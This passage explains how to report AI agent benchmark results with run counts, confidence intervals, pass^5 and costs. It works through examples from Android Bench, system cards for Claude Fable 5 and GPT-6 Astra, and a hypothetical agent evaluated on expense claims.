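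Repeating the blocked runs would probably not have helped much, since the same text can trigger the same filter again. Keeping only the runs that weren't blocked would have selected for games whose wording happened to pass the filter.

The problem recurred in 2026 with Claude Fable 5, whose filters blocked many prompts about biology and cybersecurity. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, some evaluators let the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer in its place, and the testing company Vals AI published scores both with this substitute and with refusals counted as failures. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the substitute, ranking second, and 55.56% without it, ranking 94th. On Vals AI's overall index, the two scores differed by only 0.22 points.

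Counting refusals as failures is right for customers who would get no answer after a refusal. A score that includes the substitute model's answers suits customers who would use the two models as one product. To estimate what Fable 5 itself can do, an evaluator has to report the tasks that it completed without the substitute and compare other models on the same tasks.

The organizers of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported separate pass rates for the tasks Fable 5 handled alone and those on which Opus 4.8 took over. The rates were 22.8% and 17.6%, or 22.0% overall. These figures imply that Opus 4.8 took over on about 15% of tasks, yet the same article puts the refusal rate at about 35%. The two shares may be defined differently, and publishing the number of runs behind each percentage would settle whether they are.

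### What Android Bench publishes

Google's test of agents on Android programming reports more results than most evaluations do. For each pairing of model and scaffold, it gives the share of 30 tasks passed over five runs, a 95% interval, a progress score called the completion rate, the time and the cost. In the September 2026 table in Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, GPT-6 Astra has a pass rate of 28.0% (95% interval 13.3% to 42.0%) and a completion rate of 82.2%.

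The page also lists how many of the five runs passed on each task, so readers can check what the published interval means. Astra passed 42 of 150 runs. Treating these as 150 independent results would give an interval of 21% to 35%. Calculating the uncertainty from the 30 task averages gives 13% to 43%, which is very close to the published interval. The published interval therefore describes Astra's performance on similar tasks. An interval for these 30 tasks only would be about 25% to 31%.

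The same counts also give pass^5 and pass@5, which the summary table leaves out. Astra passed six tasks in every run, five in some runs and 19 in none, so its pass^5 is 20% and its pass@5 is 37%.

In the newer table in Android Developers' *Android Bench 2.0*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 40.0% and an interval of 24% to 56%. This interval overlaps widely with Astra's, but overlap is a poor test when both agents attempted the same tasks. Comparing them task by task gives a difference of 12 points with a standard error of 6.7, whereas an unpaired comparison would have a standard error of 10.9. The 95% interval for the difference on similar tasks runs from about −2 to 26 points, so Sonnet's lead may not carry over to them. On these 30 tasks, the lead is about four times the standard error from variation between runs, so it is very unlikely to be luck.

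The two entries also differ in scaffold and effort setting. Running the benchmark once cost $1,575 with Sonnet, or about $131 per successful run, and $376 with Astra, or about $45 per successful run. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 29.3% at about $11 per successful run.

The completion rate is a poor guide to which of the leading agents finishes the most tasks. The top five have completion rates between 80.9% and 85.6%, and Sonnet's is the lowest of them. In the detailed results for ten models, completion on one task, adding a new layer to a file manager, is always between 93% and 95%, yet none of the 50 runs passed. The last requirement may be very difficult, or a test may be rejecting correct work. Reading the tests that every agent fails could show which.

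Every row of a results table should include the number of runs. Qwen3.8 Max passed 21 of 150 runs (14.0%) in September, but its score in the newer table is 12.5%. No whole number of passes out of 150 gives 12.5%, but 15 out of 120 does, so the new score probably comes from four runs per task.

### What laboratories publish with a new model

AI companies describe their tests in launch posts and in *system cards*, which cover a new model's abilities and risks. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, most coding scores in the card for Claude Fable 5 are averages over five trials at the highest effort setting, and competitors' scores come from the competitors' own cards. The competitors may have used different scaffolds and budgets.

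The best effort level also varies between tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) first reported that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench at "max" effort, then corrected this to "high" two days after publication.

*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) describes how OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra reported "the maximum at any effort". Picking the highest of several noisy scores favors lucky ones. If five effort levels were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the highest score would be about 2.3 points too high on average. An evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the effort level in a pilot and then reporting the score from a new run at that level.

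The scaffold mattered far more. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 99.9% with an especially powerful scaffold and 63% with the standard one.

Several figures in the post changed within a day or so. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, and its coding score rose from 57.7% to 57.9%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the model version, scaffold and run. If so, the change in the coding score is within the noise, and printing an interval beside each score would have shown this.

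Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card didn't give the number of items in the hallucination test. The uncertainty in a measured rate depends heavily on that number. A rate of 4% has a 95% interval of about 1.6% to 9.8% with 100 independent items, and 3.6% to 4.4% with 10,000.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Even within one setting, an agent that never fails in 100 independent runs could have a failure rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence.

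### A report on agent F

Suppose the evaluator has now tested agent F on 20 expense claims, five times each. F succeeded five times on six tasks, four times on three, three times on two, twice on one, once on two, and never on the remaining six. The report could look like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Agent | Named model version, scaffold version and effort setting |
| Budget | 2 million tokens per run |
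| Counted runs | 100 (20 tasks, 5 runs each) |
| Success rate | 52% |
| 95% interval, these tasks | 46% to 58% |
| 95% interval, similar tasks | 32% to 72% |
| Mean progress | 74% (62% to 86% for similar tasks) |
| Mean progress of failed runs | 46% |
| Spread of progress between runs of a task | Standard deviation of 16 points |
| Tasks passed always, sometimes, never | 6, 8, 6 |
| pass^5 | 30% (15% to 52% for similar tasks) |
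| Cost | $412 for 103 runs, or $7.92 per success |
| Repeated runs | 3, after the evaluator's server failed |
| Blocked runs | 5, all on one task, counted as failures |
| Success rate without the blocked task | 55% |

The wider interval for the success rate is calculated from the 20 task averages. Their standard deviation is 43 points, so the standard error is 43 / √20 = 9.6 points. With 20 tasks, the interval extends 2.09 standard errors to either side.

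These data support the conclusion that, with this scaffold and budget, F succeeded in 52% of runs on 20 test claims, and that its success rate on similar claims is probably between 32% and 72%. They don't support the conclusion that F can handle 70% of expense claims, because the 70% figure counts every task F passed at least once. They also don't show that F does three quarters of the work, because the progress score doesn't measure how long a person would take to complete the missing entries.

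The company needed an agent that gets claims right every time. F did that on six of the 20 tasks, so the company should not let it work unsupervised, although the success rate is very uncertain. Publishing the result of every run would let readers calculate anything the table omits. Android Bench publishes a summary of its run results for each task.

### What repetition costs and buys

At the published prices, running Android Bench five times costs about $7,900 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, $1,900 with GPT-6 Astra and $50 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Testing all 17 models in the newer table five times would cost about $29,000. These costs can limit what evaluators test. Paglieri and colleagues could afford to run o1-preview only on NetHack, so the best model at that game has no overall BALROG score.

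For Astra, the four extra runs cost about $1,500. They reduced the standard error of its average score on these 30 tasks from roughly 3.8 points to 1.7, but reduced the standard error of its estimated score on similar tasks only from 8.3 to 7.6. The extra runs were more useful to someone choosing an agent for dependable work, because a single run would not have distinguished the six tasks that Astra always passes from the five that it sometimes passes.

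An evaluator can save money in several ways without losing much accuracy. Auditing the tasks first costs far less, at the price that Tu and colleagues report, than running expensive agents on broken tasks. A cheap model can find most faults in the setup, and a pass with DeepSeek costs about $10. If only the scorer changes, the evaluator can rescore the saved runs. A stopping rule fixed in advance, as described in the previous section, can end a comparison early when one agent is far ahead.

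Another option is to run every task twice and add three runs only where the first two disagree. If Astra's true pass rates match its observed ones, this would have taken about 66 runs instead of 150. The average should use only the first two runs of each task, since including the extra runs would bias the estimates. For example, a task that the agent passes 20% of the time would get an average estimate of 14%. The method also misses many unstable tasks. The first two runs would have agreed on about three of Astra's five unstable tasks, and the evaluator would have wrongly recorded those as tasks that Astra always or never passes.
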